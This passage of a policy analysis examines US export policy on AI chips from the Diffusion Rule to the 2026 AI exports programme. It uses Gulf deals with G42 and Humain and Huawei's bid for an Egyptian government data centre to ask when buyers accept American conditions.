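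Defenders of the rule replied that China had little to sell, and the production figures support them. If a Huawei 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, Poland would have needed about 83,000 of them to match its ordinary allocation of 50,000 H100s. If seven countries had replaced that allocation with Huawei chips evenly over three years, they would have needed almost 200,000 chips each year. That is nearly all the AI chips that the US Commerce Department expected China to make in 2025, or about half of the highest estimate.

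BIS considered whether buyers had alternatives when deciding what to control. It exempted models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations partly because buyers could get such models from foreign sources, which would have made a control ineffective. By the same reasoning, it made sense to control chips while foreign buyers had no other large source. But the caps ran to 2027, and a government planning a national AI system in 2025 might have started working with Huawei early in case it needed more chips later.

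Smith's argument also depends on how many buyers would have reached the cap. A buyer who cannot accept a condition such as inspections may refuse American chips altogether, but one who reaches a cap can keep its American chips and go elsewhere only for the rest. Many governments would never have reached the cap. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a government keeps under its own control. Outside that group, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, whereas buying up to the cap of 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion.

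But private data centres need far more chips than most government projects, so the cap could have mattered a great deal in a country where local companies wanted to build them for foreign customers. A few rich governments also wanted many more chips than the cap allowed. Smith's warning was therefore most plausible for a small number of large buyers, the same ones China would have found hardest to supply.

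### Why the rule tells us little about purchases

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. Before then, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Because the rule was never enforced, no country reached its cap under it, and no buyer had to choose between accepting vetting and buying from Huawei because of it.

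The reactions therefore show only what governments and companies said when they had good reason to exaggerate. A new president was about to take office, and a government that wanted to move up to the allied group would gain by sounding ready to buy elsewhere. The Commission's statement is still informative because it asked for unlimited access to American chips, so European officials evidently wanted more of them. Complaining about too few chips is different from objecting to the security conditions, and the rule did not last long enough to show whether many buyers found those conditions unacceptable.

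### From caps to a menu

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on exporting American AI technology, on 23 July 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme, and the department launched the American AI Exports Program on the final day, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

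Companies then had to wait more than five months to apply. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, set out the detailed terms in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

Under these terms, American companies form a consortium and offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. American diplomats and trade officials present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies, which can buy only the layers they want. For example, a ministry could buy chips and security software without buying an American chatbot.

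The government can introduce the sellers to foreign officials, give their export licence applications priority, and refer the project to federal agencies that offer finance. Applicants could ask for specific support, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. But the International Trade Administration guaranteed none of it. Each agency still decides whether to lend, and BIS can still refuse the licence.

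Buyers face fewer explicit demands than under the Diffusion Rule, because most of the programme's conditions apply to the sellers. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American. The company that owns the AI model must usually be majority American. However, an American company can build a package around an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, as long as no Chinese company developed it. Security measures should meet American standards or comparable ones.

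For the buyer, the most restrictive condition may be the ban on companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The ban covers consortium members, subcontractors and the local firms that install and maintain the system. A telecoms operator in Jakarta that relies on a Chinese-owned firm for maintenance would have to use a different firm for this project. This is much less demanding than removing Huawei from a whole supply chain, but the ordinary export rules also apply.

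In exceptional cases, the Commerce Department also lets a foreign "national champion" (a company its government wants to support) be the main supplier of hardware or AI models in a package for its own country. A French company could be the main model supplier in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco. This addresses a complaint about control that higher caps would not have resolved.

### Where the programme stood in late 2026

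Applications to the American AI Exports Program closed on 30 June 2026. The Commerce Department had received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). That was three times its internal estimate, a department official said in a report by the news agency IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work. The number of applications shows that American companies wanted government support, but it doesn't show what foreigners wanted to buy.

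On 16 November the U.S. Department of Commerce named the first 33 consortia (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). This was about two months later than its timetable allowed for a complete application filed on the last day. By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. From 30 November companies could also apply in "on-demand" groups for support for a single deal. The department requires these groups to supply only the layers the deal needs.

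No sale through the programme's menu was publicly known by early December, which is unsurprising because the first designations had been made less than three weeks earlier. The programme's terms included no dedicated funding, only referrals to agencies that have their own. The US government has separately made a counter-offer in Egypt and brought money into its dealings with Malaysia, and both cases involve an actual buyer.

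A more serious doubt is whether the programme will change any decisions. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce, for example, is a business software company on the list that was already supporting government work in more than 30 countries, according to Stan. Another such contract would count as a success for the programme without showing that any buyer had turned down a Chinese offer.

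The Commerce Department anticipated this. It said a proposal would generally have a stronger case if the buyer was choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and American help could sway the decision. But it could approve a package for any market, and it promised to approve every eligible proposal it found to be in the national interest, without ranking them. With 33 packages already on the menu, officials will have to decide where to spend their limited time.

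The biggest exports have come through direct agreements between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) set out a deal for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third would go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The terms cover physical and remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. This looks a lot like the Diffusion Rule's arrangement for vetted companies, except that Washington negotiates the number of chips case by case instead of publishing it in advance.

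### Pax Silica: an offer of status

The State Department's Pax Silica partnership recognizes countries as trusted partners in the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. Its first signatories, in December 2025, included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Singapore and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Five of these nine countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, so a government that resented second-tier status in 2025 could belong to the same partnership as America's closest allies a year later.

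The benefits of Pax Silica membership are less clear than the status. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported an expansion in June, and *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a State Department effort in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods among allies. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, reported in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) that the United States and nine partners had signed a San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains. It also reported a proposal for a $250 million fund and raised questions about how Washington would pay for it. Even if Congress provides all the money, it would buy only about 10,000 H100s. Membership also does not remove licence requirements. BIS put Singapore, an early signatory, on the November 2026 list of countries that need a licence.

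### What caps and promotion assume about buyers

The Diffusion Rule only made sense if most buyers valued American chips far more than any alternative they could get. BIS expected buyers to accept a limited supply or, if they wanted more, to go through an intrusive vetting process. In the earlier comparison, $V_g$, the value of the governed chips, had to be high enough to outweigh a large $C$, the cost of the conditions.

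The exports programme assumes that at least some buyers are close to indifferent between American and Chinese chips. Priority licensing lowers $C$, and a subsidised loan lowers the price, $P_g$. A buyer who already strongly preferred American chips would need neither, although a loan could help one who couldn't afford them. Financing may matter most in poorer countries, where the realistic alternative to an American data centre is often no data centre.

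Each assumption can be true of different buyers, since a ministry with a modest national-language model needs the best chips less than a cloud company that trains large models. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exception would have let many such ministries avoid the caps, though they would still have had to deal directly with the exporter and complete the paperwork. The rule was therefore less likely to drive away small buyers than its critics suggested, but it offered them nothing to match a subsidy from Huawei.

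Washington has not fully moved from restricting chip exports to promoting them. On the day the Commerce Department named the 33 consortia, BIS released its new licensing rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the rule as a tightening of chip sales to data centres abroad. A company in Thailand thus became subject to a licence requirement just as American officials gained packages to offer it. The two policies reinforce each other, since priority in the licensing queue helps only buyers whose chips need a licence. The Diffusion Rule had similarly used its caps to make vetted status attractive.

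Promotion does less to reduce $K$, the expected loss from a later cut-off or change in terms. Under the rules as published, a Brazilian data-centre company faced a national cap in January 2025, no cap after May, and a licence requirement in November 2026. A US government loan makes the chips cheaper, but it would not reassure a buyer who expects the rules to change again before the loan is repaid.

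The programme could eventually produce better evidence about buyers than the Diffusion Rule did. The International Trade Administration required every applicant to identify the foreign competition in its target markets. Applicants had a reason to exaggerate Chinese competition to strengthen their case, but the Commerce Department now has 78 applications that should describe where American companies think they face Chinese rivals. It could compare them with what buyers in those countries later choose.

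## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: accepting conditions for scale

Two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, are the clearest examples of buyers accepting American conditions. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and Humain's chief executive promised never to buy any. Both companies wanted hundreds of thousands of American chips, but the licences they received in November 2025 covered far fewer. G42 has since accepted closer American monitoring.

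### G42 gives up its Chinese hardware

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats attacking the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, says that G42 built its infrastructure partly with Huawei and had close ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI. American officials feared that China could gain access to US technology through G42. In late 2023, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

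Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 the following April. Its president, Brad Smith, joined the board, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The investment required negotiation with the Biden administration, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, citing the Financial Times. Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024) reported that officials welcomed the deal because it removed Huawei.

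Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, which Microsoft (2024) said they wrote in close consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Much of this resembles what BIS asks of a vetted data centre, but here an American company with a seat on G42's board is also in a position to notice a breach.

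G42's decision is better evidence of tolerance for American conditions than most chip purchases, because the company already had Chinese hardware and had to replace it. The immediate gain was modest. Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to get licences for the UAE under the Biden administration. Those licences let it install chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s, a model from 2020, in its own data centres there. G42 presumably accepted the conditions early in the hope of getting a much larger supply later.

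### The May 2025 agreements

The prospect of that larger supply emerged in May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf in the same week that BIS announced it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. The UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026), it will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States once complete. G42 is building the first large part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies.

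Under a draft agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest (Freifeld, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*). A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025) estimated that G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a vetted Emirati company about 320,000 by 2027.

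Reserving four fifths of the chips for American operators was probably the most important condition for Washington. An American cloud company is subject to American courts and has a large business at home to lose, so American officials have less need to inspect its data centre in Abu Dhabi. The arrangement also suited the UAE, which has land, energy and capital and could earn money from American tenants. But foreign companies would own most of the computing power in the country, leaving the UAE far short of sovereign AI in the strict sense.

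The UAE also agreed to invest in the United States. GuruFocus' *Nvidia (NVDA) Set to Export 500,000 AI Chips Annually to UAE*, summarising Reuters, said that G42 would have to build one data centre in the United States for each one it built at home. BIS has since confirmed a commitment to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, but without giving a ratio. The UAE may have conceded less than it seems, because it is wealthy and apparently wanted American assets anyway. Its ambassador in Washington, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), described investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories as part of the country's long-term strategy.

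### Humain's promise about Huawei

In the same month, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, which would need several hundred thousand Nvidia processors. Construction began that summer in Riyadh and Dammam. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that Humain had local approval to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips but still needed permission from Washington.

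While it waited, Humain gave American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in an October 2025 interview reported in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

Humain was a new company with little or no Chinese equipment to replace, so its promise was a much smaller sacrifice than G42's removal of Huawei hardware. It did give up the ability to credibly threaten to buy from China later, but Amin evidently thought a licence was worth more than that bargaining power. He also said "in our case", and the reported guarantee does not bind Saudi ministries or telecoms companies.

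### Announced, licensed and running

Three weeks after the interview, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors their compliance. The department did not list the requirements. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

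| Date | Buyer | Stage | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE as a whole | Draft agreement | 500,000 chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42 | Freifeld |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Licensed | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, supplied as GB300s | Microsoft |
| November 2025 | Humain | Announced | 600,000 chips | Hancock |
| November 2025 | G42 | Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s | US Commerce Department |
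| November 2025 | Humain | Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s | US Commerce Department |
| October 2026 | Humain | Planned, from late 2026 | About 27,000 processors | Hancock |

Humain's licence thus covered about 6 percent of what it had just announced, and G42's covered about a third of one year's share under the draft. These fractions would double if the announcements counted processors and the licences counted GB300s, which contain two processors each. Fortune (2025) also reported Humain's plans for 150,000 chips in Riyadh with Amazon and a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI, both of which may be part of the 600,000.

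Deliveries are harder to trace. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first chips would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate into operation, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Humain's latest plan allows about 3.1 kilowatts per processor, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 35,000 GB300s with two processors each would draw about 218 megawatts, so the licence was probably sized for Stargate's first phase, which is 4 percent of the planned campus.

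In Saudi Arabia, Humain had a cloud service running on Nvidia's B300 systems by September 2026. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported that government and business customers were already using it, and that customers were also using systems with chips from AMD, another American designer. The software company Adobe was due to move some of its AI work onto Humain systems with chips from Qualcomm, a third American designer. TelecomTV gave no quantities. The October plan with Nvidia adds up to 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Large deployments under that plan start only in mid-2027, two years after the launch, and Humain will still be far from 600,000 chips then.

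### What the UAE's new status changes

In February 2026 G42 agreed to let American officials see who was using its data centres. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that the company was building a "common operating picture", which according to TNW is meant to let American policymakers confirm that nobody is using G42's clusters in ways that break export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said it might spread to other members of Pax Silica.

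Five months later, news reports said that the United States had moved the UAE into the export-control group it uses for close allies and had freed its chip purchases from licensing. BIS published the rule in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), and its text confirms the move but not the general freedom to buy chips. From 10 July the UAE left two groups that restrict exports because of concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons. It joined group A:5, whose members include South Korea and many European countries. For AI chips, however, BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only a list of approved buyers:

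- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

A private Emirati data-centre company that is not on this list still needs a licence, but it can ask BIS to add it. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Approved buyers must still follow the rules on prohibited uses and users, and everyone who will use the exported chips must also be on the list. According to the law firm analysis published by Conventus Law, companies should continue to check for sanctioned parties and keep records.

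BIS estimated that the rule would save exporters about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. But a company planning a gigawatt of data centres cares much more about whether and when it will get approval than about the paperwork.

G42's position is still weak on that point. It and Core42 must apply again to stay on the list unless they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, but had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment. TNW argues that each of G42's concessions has secured only temporary permission, and that American ownership would be a permanent solution.

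The first half of this argument fits the record well, but the second goes too far, because BIS named the eight American companies in the same list and could change that list too. The rule also lets G42 apply for renewed approval while remaining Emirati, though it would be applying to officials who had already told it what they preferred. If G42 sells, Washington will have gone from setting conditions on a foreign buyer to replacing that buyer with an American one, and the sale would be weaker evidence about whether foreign companies will accept conditions.

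Congress could add further restrictions. Hancock reported in November 2026 that senior lawmakers from both parties wanted to include chip controls in the annual defence bill. A company that has done nearly everything Washington asked therefore still faces a large expected loss from a change in terms ($K$ in the earlier comparison).

### Chinese ties and American objections

Neither state has cut itself off from Chinese technology. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, telecoms operators in the UAE have bought its 5G equipment, and both countries have bought Chinese armed drones. The American demands mainly concerned what is in or near the data centres with American chips, so they were much easier to accept than a demand to remove Chinese equipment from the whole country would have been.

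The Senate Banking Democrats doubt that even G42 fully cut its ties to China. They cite reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, which would have kept the money in Abu Dhabi's hands. They also cite an allegation attributed to American intelligence officials that G42 provided US technology that China used to improve its missiles. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had severed its Chinese ties. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can remove every Huawei server while its owners keep shares in Chinese firms.

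Other critics worry more about who uses the chips than about who owns them. In July 2026, Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* ("Trump unblocks chips for the Emirates, despite the Chinese risk"), reported fears that G42 could rent its computing power to China. The November rule on remote access addresses much of this risk, and G42's monitoring system could help enforce it. But the Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 owns the framework behind its assurances and could shape the standards to suit its own purchases.

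Four days before Trump's inauguration, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, in a deal worth about $500 million. In their most serious charge, the Democrats list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and say they "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. According to TNW, nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

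The order of events does not prove an exchange of favours, and Humain received an identical licence on the same day. But if the investment did help, the UAE's experience would be a poor guide to what other buyers can expect, because few could offer anything similar.

### Why they accepted

Huawei could hardly have supplied chips on this scale. Given McGuire's fivefold performance gap, matching one licence for 35,000 GB300s would have taken about 350,000 Huawei chips. Matching both would have taken 700,000, and McGuire lists figures for Huawei's 2025 output that range from 200,000 to 400,000. Huawei's offers in the Gulf that year were small.

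The alternatives G42 pursued were also American chip designers. In September 2025 it was looking to AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras as well as Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). All three sell under the same export rules as Nvidia, so buying from them protects G42 against high prices and shortages at Nvidia but not against US export restrictions.

Semafor also reported that G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI to rent space on the campus. These companies run their services on American chips or on chips of their own design, and could hardly move those services to Ascend chips while BIS warns that the chips probably break American law. An Abu Dhabi campus full of Huawei chips would therefore have lost most of its intended customers, however well the chips worked. The same applies to Humain's projects with xAI and Amazon.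 The value of the alternative, $V_a$, was low in the Gulf partly because G42 and Humain wanted to rent space to American firms, which most buyers do not want to do.

Both states also depend on the United States for their defence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the July rule in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that year. The same rule eased exports of military equipment, satellites and drone parts. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Iran has threatened the Stargate site, so G42 needs the United States to protect its American chips.

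The war helps to explain why Washington relaxed its terms in 2026, but not why G42 gave up Huawei hardware in 2023 and 2024. The longer defence relationship might explain that, since a government that buys American weapons and hosts American forces has reasons to avoid a quarrel over servers, even if it thinks the conditions excessive. It is hard to judge how much this mattered, because commercial incentives also favoured accepting the conditions throughout. The UAE's drone purchases suggest that it has resisted American pressure in other fields when it had a good Chinese alternative, so dependence on American protection was probably not enough by itself.

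The lack of a comparable Chinese supply seems to explain most of the outcome, and the defence relationship seems to have made the conditions easier to accept. If G42 had turned down a firm offer of several hundred thousand Ascend chips, that would have been stronger evidence of a lasting preference for American ones. The case shows that a very wealthy buyer with its own ambitions will accept exclusion of a Chinese supplier, American tenants and foreign monitoring when it gains enough in return. A ministry that needs only a few thousand chips for its own services has much less to gain from such a bargain, and Huawei might be able to supply all of them.

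## Egypt: Huawei's tender bid and the American counter-offer

In 2026 the Egyptian government held a tender for AI data centres small enough for Huawei to supply. Huawei offered to build them with 2,008 of its chips, and American officials then tried to organise a rival bid. This may have been the first time the United States and China competed for the same government AI data centre. No winner was publicly known by early December. In September Egypt announced a much larger project with Nvidia technology. That project may have little to do with the tender, though some coverage presented it as a victory for Washington.

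### What Huawei offered

Bloomberg revealed the bid on 26 August, citing documents and unnamed people familiar with it. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper that carried the report in Arabic, Huawei proposed 1,408 chips from its Ascend 950 series for a cloud that would train AI models. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, would go into two inference clusters. Huawei planned to build everything within 12 months.

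Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*, identified the main chip as the 950DT. This was a better offer than Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers had received in 2025, when Huawei offered them only its second-best model because it could not make enough of the best one.

The data centres were for military, surveillance and other government uses. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese surveillance company. Both companies have been on a US blacklist since 2019. Their 102-page presentation described software that would recognise vehicles and people using a national population database, and a platform that would show officials a panorama of the city on one screen. One slide included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among examples of video applications. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) also lists the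 civil registry among the uses, so some of the work would have been ordinary administration.

### The order in Nvidia chips

On the American regulators' measure, the 950 rates about 8,000 units and Nvidia's B200 about 36,000. If all 2,008 chips were 950s, they would match

$$\frac{2{,}008 \times 8{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 450$$

The estimate of 450 B200s assumes that both chips reach the same share of their rated speed in practice, which probably overstates Huawei's performance because its software is less mature. McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are five times as powerful gives about 400, and Bloomberg also arrived at a few hundred. The estimate would be lower if Huawei used 910Bs for inference. 450 processors is less than 1 percent of what the United States licensed for G42 alone.

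The training cloud could still have produced a serious Arabic-language model. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a model's internal number) for each token (a fragment of text). If the cloud's 1,408 chips ran at 35 percent of their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, they could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in about three weeks. At the same speed, they would take more than six years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule.

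At about 16 million units, the order was also within that rule's small-order exception, which would have let one buyer import 26.9 million a year without a licence. AI chips for Egypt have needed American approval since 2023. Judged by quantity alone, an Egyptian ministry could therefore have bought the Nvidia equivalent more easily under the rule that critics said would push countries towards China than under the rules in force in August 2026.

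Adeli expected Huawei to be faster than any American supplier and probably cheaper. The speed is plausible, but the lower price is harder to believe without a subsidy. At the prices Chinese customers faced in September, 2,008 of the 950DT cards would cost about $74 million. Roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's older H100s would match their combined rated speed for about $25 million. Huawei had good reason to offer a large discount, since a sale to Egypt would have been its first publicly known export of Ascend chips. The actual price Huawei offered is not public.

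### Washington's response and Xi's visit

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department approached companies including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium. A department spokesman told Bloomberg that the United States was discussing American AI with dozens of countries, including Egypt, and was ready to work with them in ways that respected their sovereignty.

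MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* noted in late August that nobody had confirmed a final American proposal, and none has become public since. Later coverage often called the American effort a rival offer, which overstates how far it got. The administration's programme for exporting AI packages could not have supplied a ready-made one, because it had not yet approved any.

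American officials had little time if they hoped to act before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in a decade. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, wrote during the visit that Xi and President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi were signing agreements on AI and technology transfer. An article by the news agency AFP, published in Estado de Minas as *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), reported that they had promised closer cooperation on AI and technology but signed no deal. AFP's account is more reliable because it came after the visit.

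The absence of a deal doesn't mean that Egypt rejected Huawei. A government still evaluating bids would normally avoid announcing a winner at a summit, and a week later Thompson (2026) noted on the website Informed Comment that Egypt had yet to announce a decision.

### The Nvidia project announced in September

On 9 September Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, announced what the government called the country's first large AI data centre. The plan is for 200 megawatts and $1 billion of investment, starting with 20 megawatts and $200 million over the first three years. The builders are Vodafone Business, part of the British telecoms group; Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian energy and infrastructure company; and Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology company and Nvidia's main partner on the continent.

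*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) recounts, in order, Huawei's bid, the American response, Xi's visit and the Nvidia project, and treats the result as a sign that Chinese technology ties in the region are broader than they are deep. That may be right, but the sequence is weak evidence for it. Three companies could hardly have negotiated a billion-dollar joint venture in the two weeks after Bloomberg's report. None of the three is American, and the named partners do not include AMD or Microsoft, which the State Department had approached.

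The announcement also combined two agreements. TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals in $1bn AI bet* describes a potential $1 billion joint venture to build the data centre and a separate deal between Vodafone and Cassava for an "AI factory". It links only the second to Nvidia. Cassava Technologies says in *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory* that the factory will rent out Nvidia computing power to government bodies, industry and consumers while keeping their data in Egypt.

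The budget also suggests that much of the project is buildings and power. At the 3.1 kilowatts per processor in Humain's plan, 200 megawatts could run about 65,000 Nvidia processors. Even at $25,000 each, those would cost $1.6 billion, so the $1 billion cannot cover a data centre full of Nvidia chips. AFP's report does not give the number of chips or mention the American licence that the partners will need.

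Huawei offered the government a dedicated system within a year, with surveillance software included, while the three companies in the September project plan a commercial data centre that will take three years to reach its first 20 megawatts. The two could still compete for some work. The equivalent of Huawei's whole system, about 450 B200s, would need only 1.4 megawatts, so a ministry could rent that capacity in the new data centre. That would substitute American chips for Chinese ones, but nobody has reported that Egypt intends it.

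The project was still going ahead in November, when TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026) reported that the Egyptian unit of Vodacom, a South African telecoms group, would invest through the joint venture. A week later, XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026) described another project, between the American company Aedan Looking Glass and a Saudi-backed developer, but neither announcement settled the outcome of the tender.

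### Whether Egypt used the bid as leverage

Egypt has a record of dealing with several powers at once. Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) describes its approach as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment", with Washington first among partners that also include China, Russia and some European countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged after Xi's visit that neither Cairo nor Beijing wanted an exclusive relationship. Such a government would see that a Chinese bid could help it negotiate with the Americans, even if it never meant to accept the bid.

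Bloomberg reported that Egypt had not been a high priority in the administration's AI diplomacy, and that the State Department began calling companies when it learned what Huawei had proposed. But American interest had started earlier. Amazon's cloud division discussed AI computing with the minister in May, according to Zawya. *Egypt is a serious market with tremendous potential* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that an assistant secretary of commerce presented plans for data centres, cloud infrastructure and Arabic-language AI at a US Embassy forum in July. Private investment was growing too, with ten data-centre licences in two years, according to *Egypt Bets on Data Centers and AI to Drive Digital Economy Growth* (Quenum, 2026).

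Huawei's bid probably made Egypt a higher priority for Washington. It is unclear whether the bid improved the American terms, because no American loan, discount or promise of a licence for the tendered system is public. On 3 September, Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026) reported that Hindi had met Heka Data and a group of American developers about a large AI hub. The timing suggests that Egypt may have been using Chinese interest to attract Americans, but the minister may also have been meeting any investor he could.

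Egypt could have attracted both offers without a clever strategy, since governments hold tenders to get competing offers and Huawei has worked in Egypt for decades. An American offer that improved after the Chinese bid, and that Egypt then accepted, would be stronger evidence of leverage.

Egypt could also split its purchases, with Nvidia chips in commercial data centres and Huawei's Ascend chips in a government one. The US government might accept this, as it has accepted Huawei's other business in the Gulf. Headlines that treated either contract as Egypt choosing a side would then be wrong.

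### Conditions on a security system

Conditions on use would probably have been harder for Egypt to accept in this tender than in an ordinary cloud business. A commercial operator already keeps records of its customers, but a security ministry might not want to tell a foreign government which agencies use its computers or what for, let alone admit American inspectors to a building that holds its population database. If the licence also barred certain kinds of surveillance, the ministry might not be able to use the system for everything it wanted. In the earlier comparison, such a bar lowers $V_g$, the value of the American chips, and raises $C$, the cost of the conditions.

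The ministry would also have less reason than G42 to accept that drawback. Huawei was a poor alternative for G42 because G42 needed the fastest chips and stood to lose American tenants. The ministry's software for checking number plates or faces doesn't need the fastest chips, and its system has no American tenants.

But Bloomberg reported that nobody knew which applications an American offer would cover or whether it would restrict any of them. American officials don't object to all military users, since the July 2026 rule for the UAE listed the Emirati armed forces as an approved buyer. Egypt is an old American security partner and might have obtained similar approval.

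Huawei's system would also have let foreigners in, so an Egyptian general worried about American inspectors would have some reason to worry about Chinese engineers too. Adeli points out that the company supplying the chips may also provide the software, maintenance and upgrades, which gives it lasting influence over how a government works.

### What a buyer like Egypt can expect

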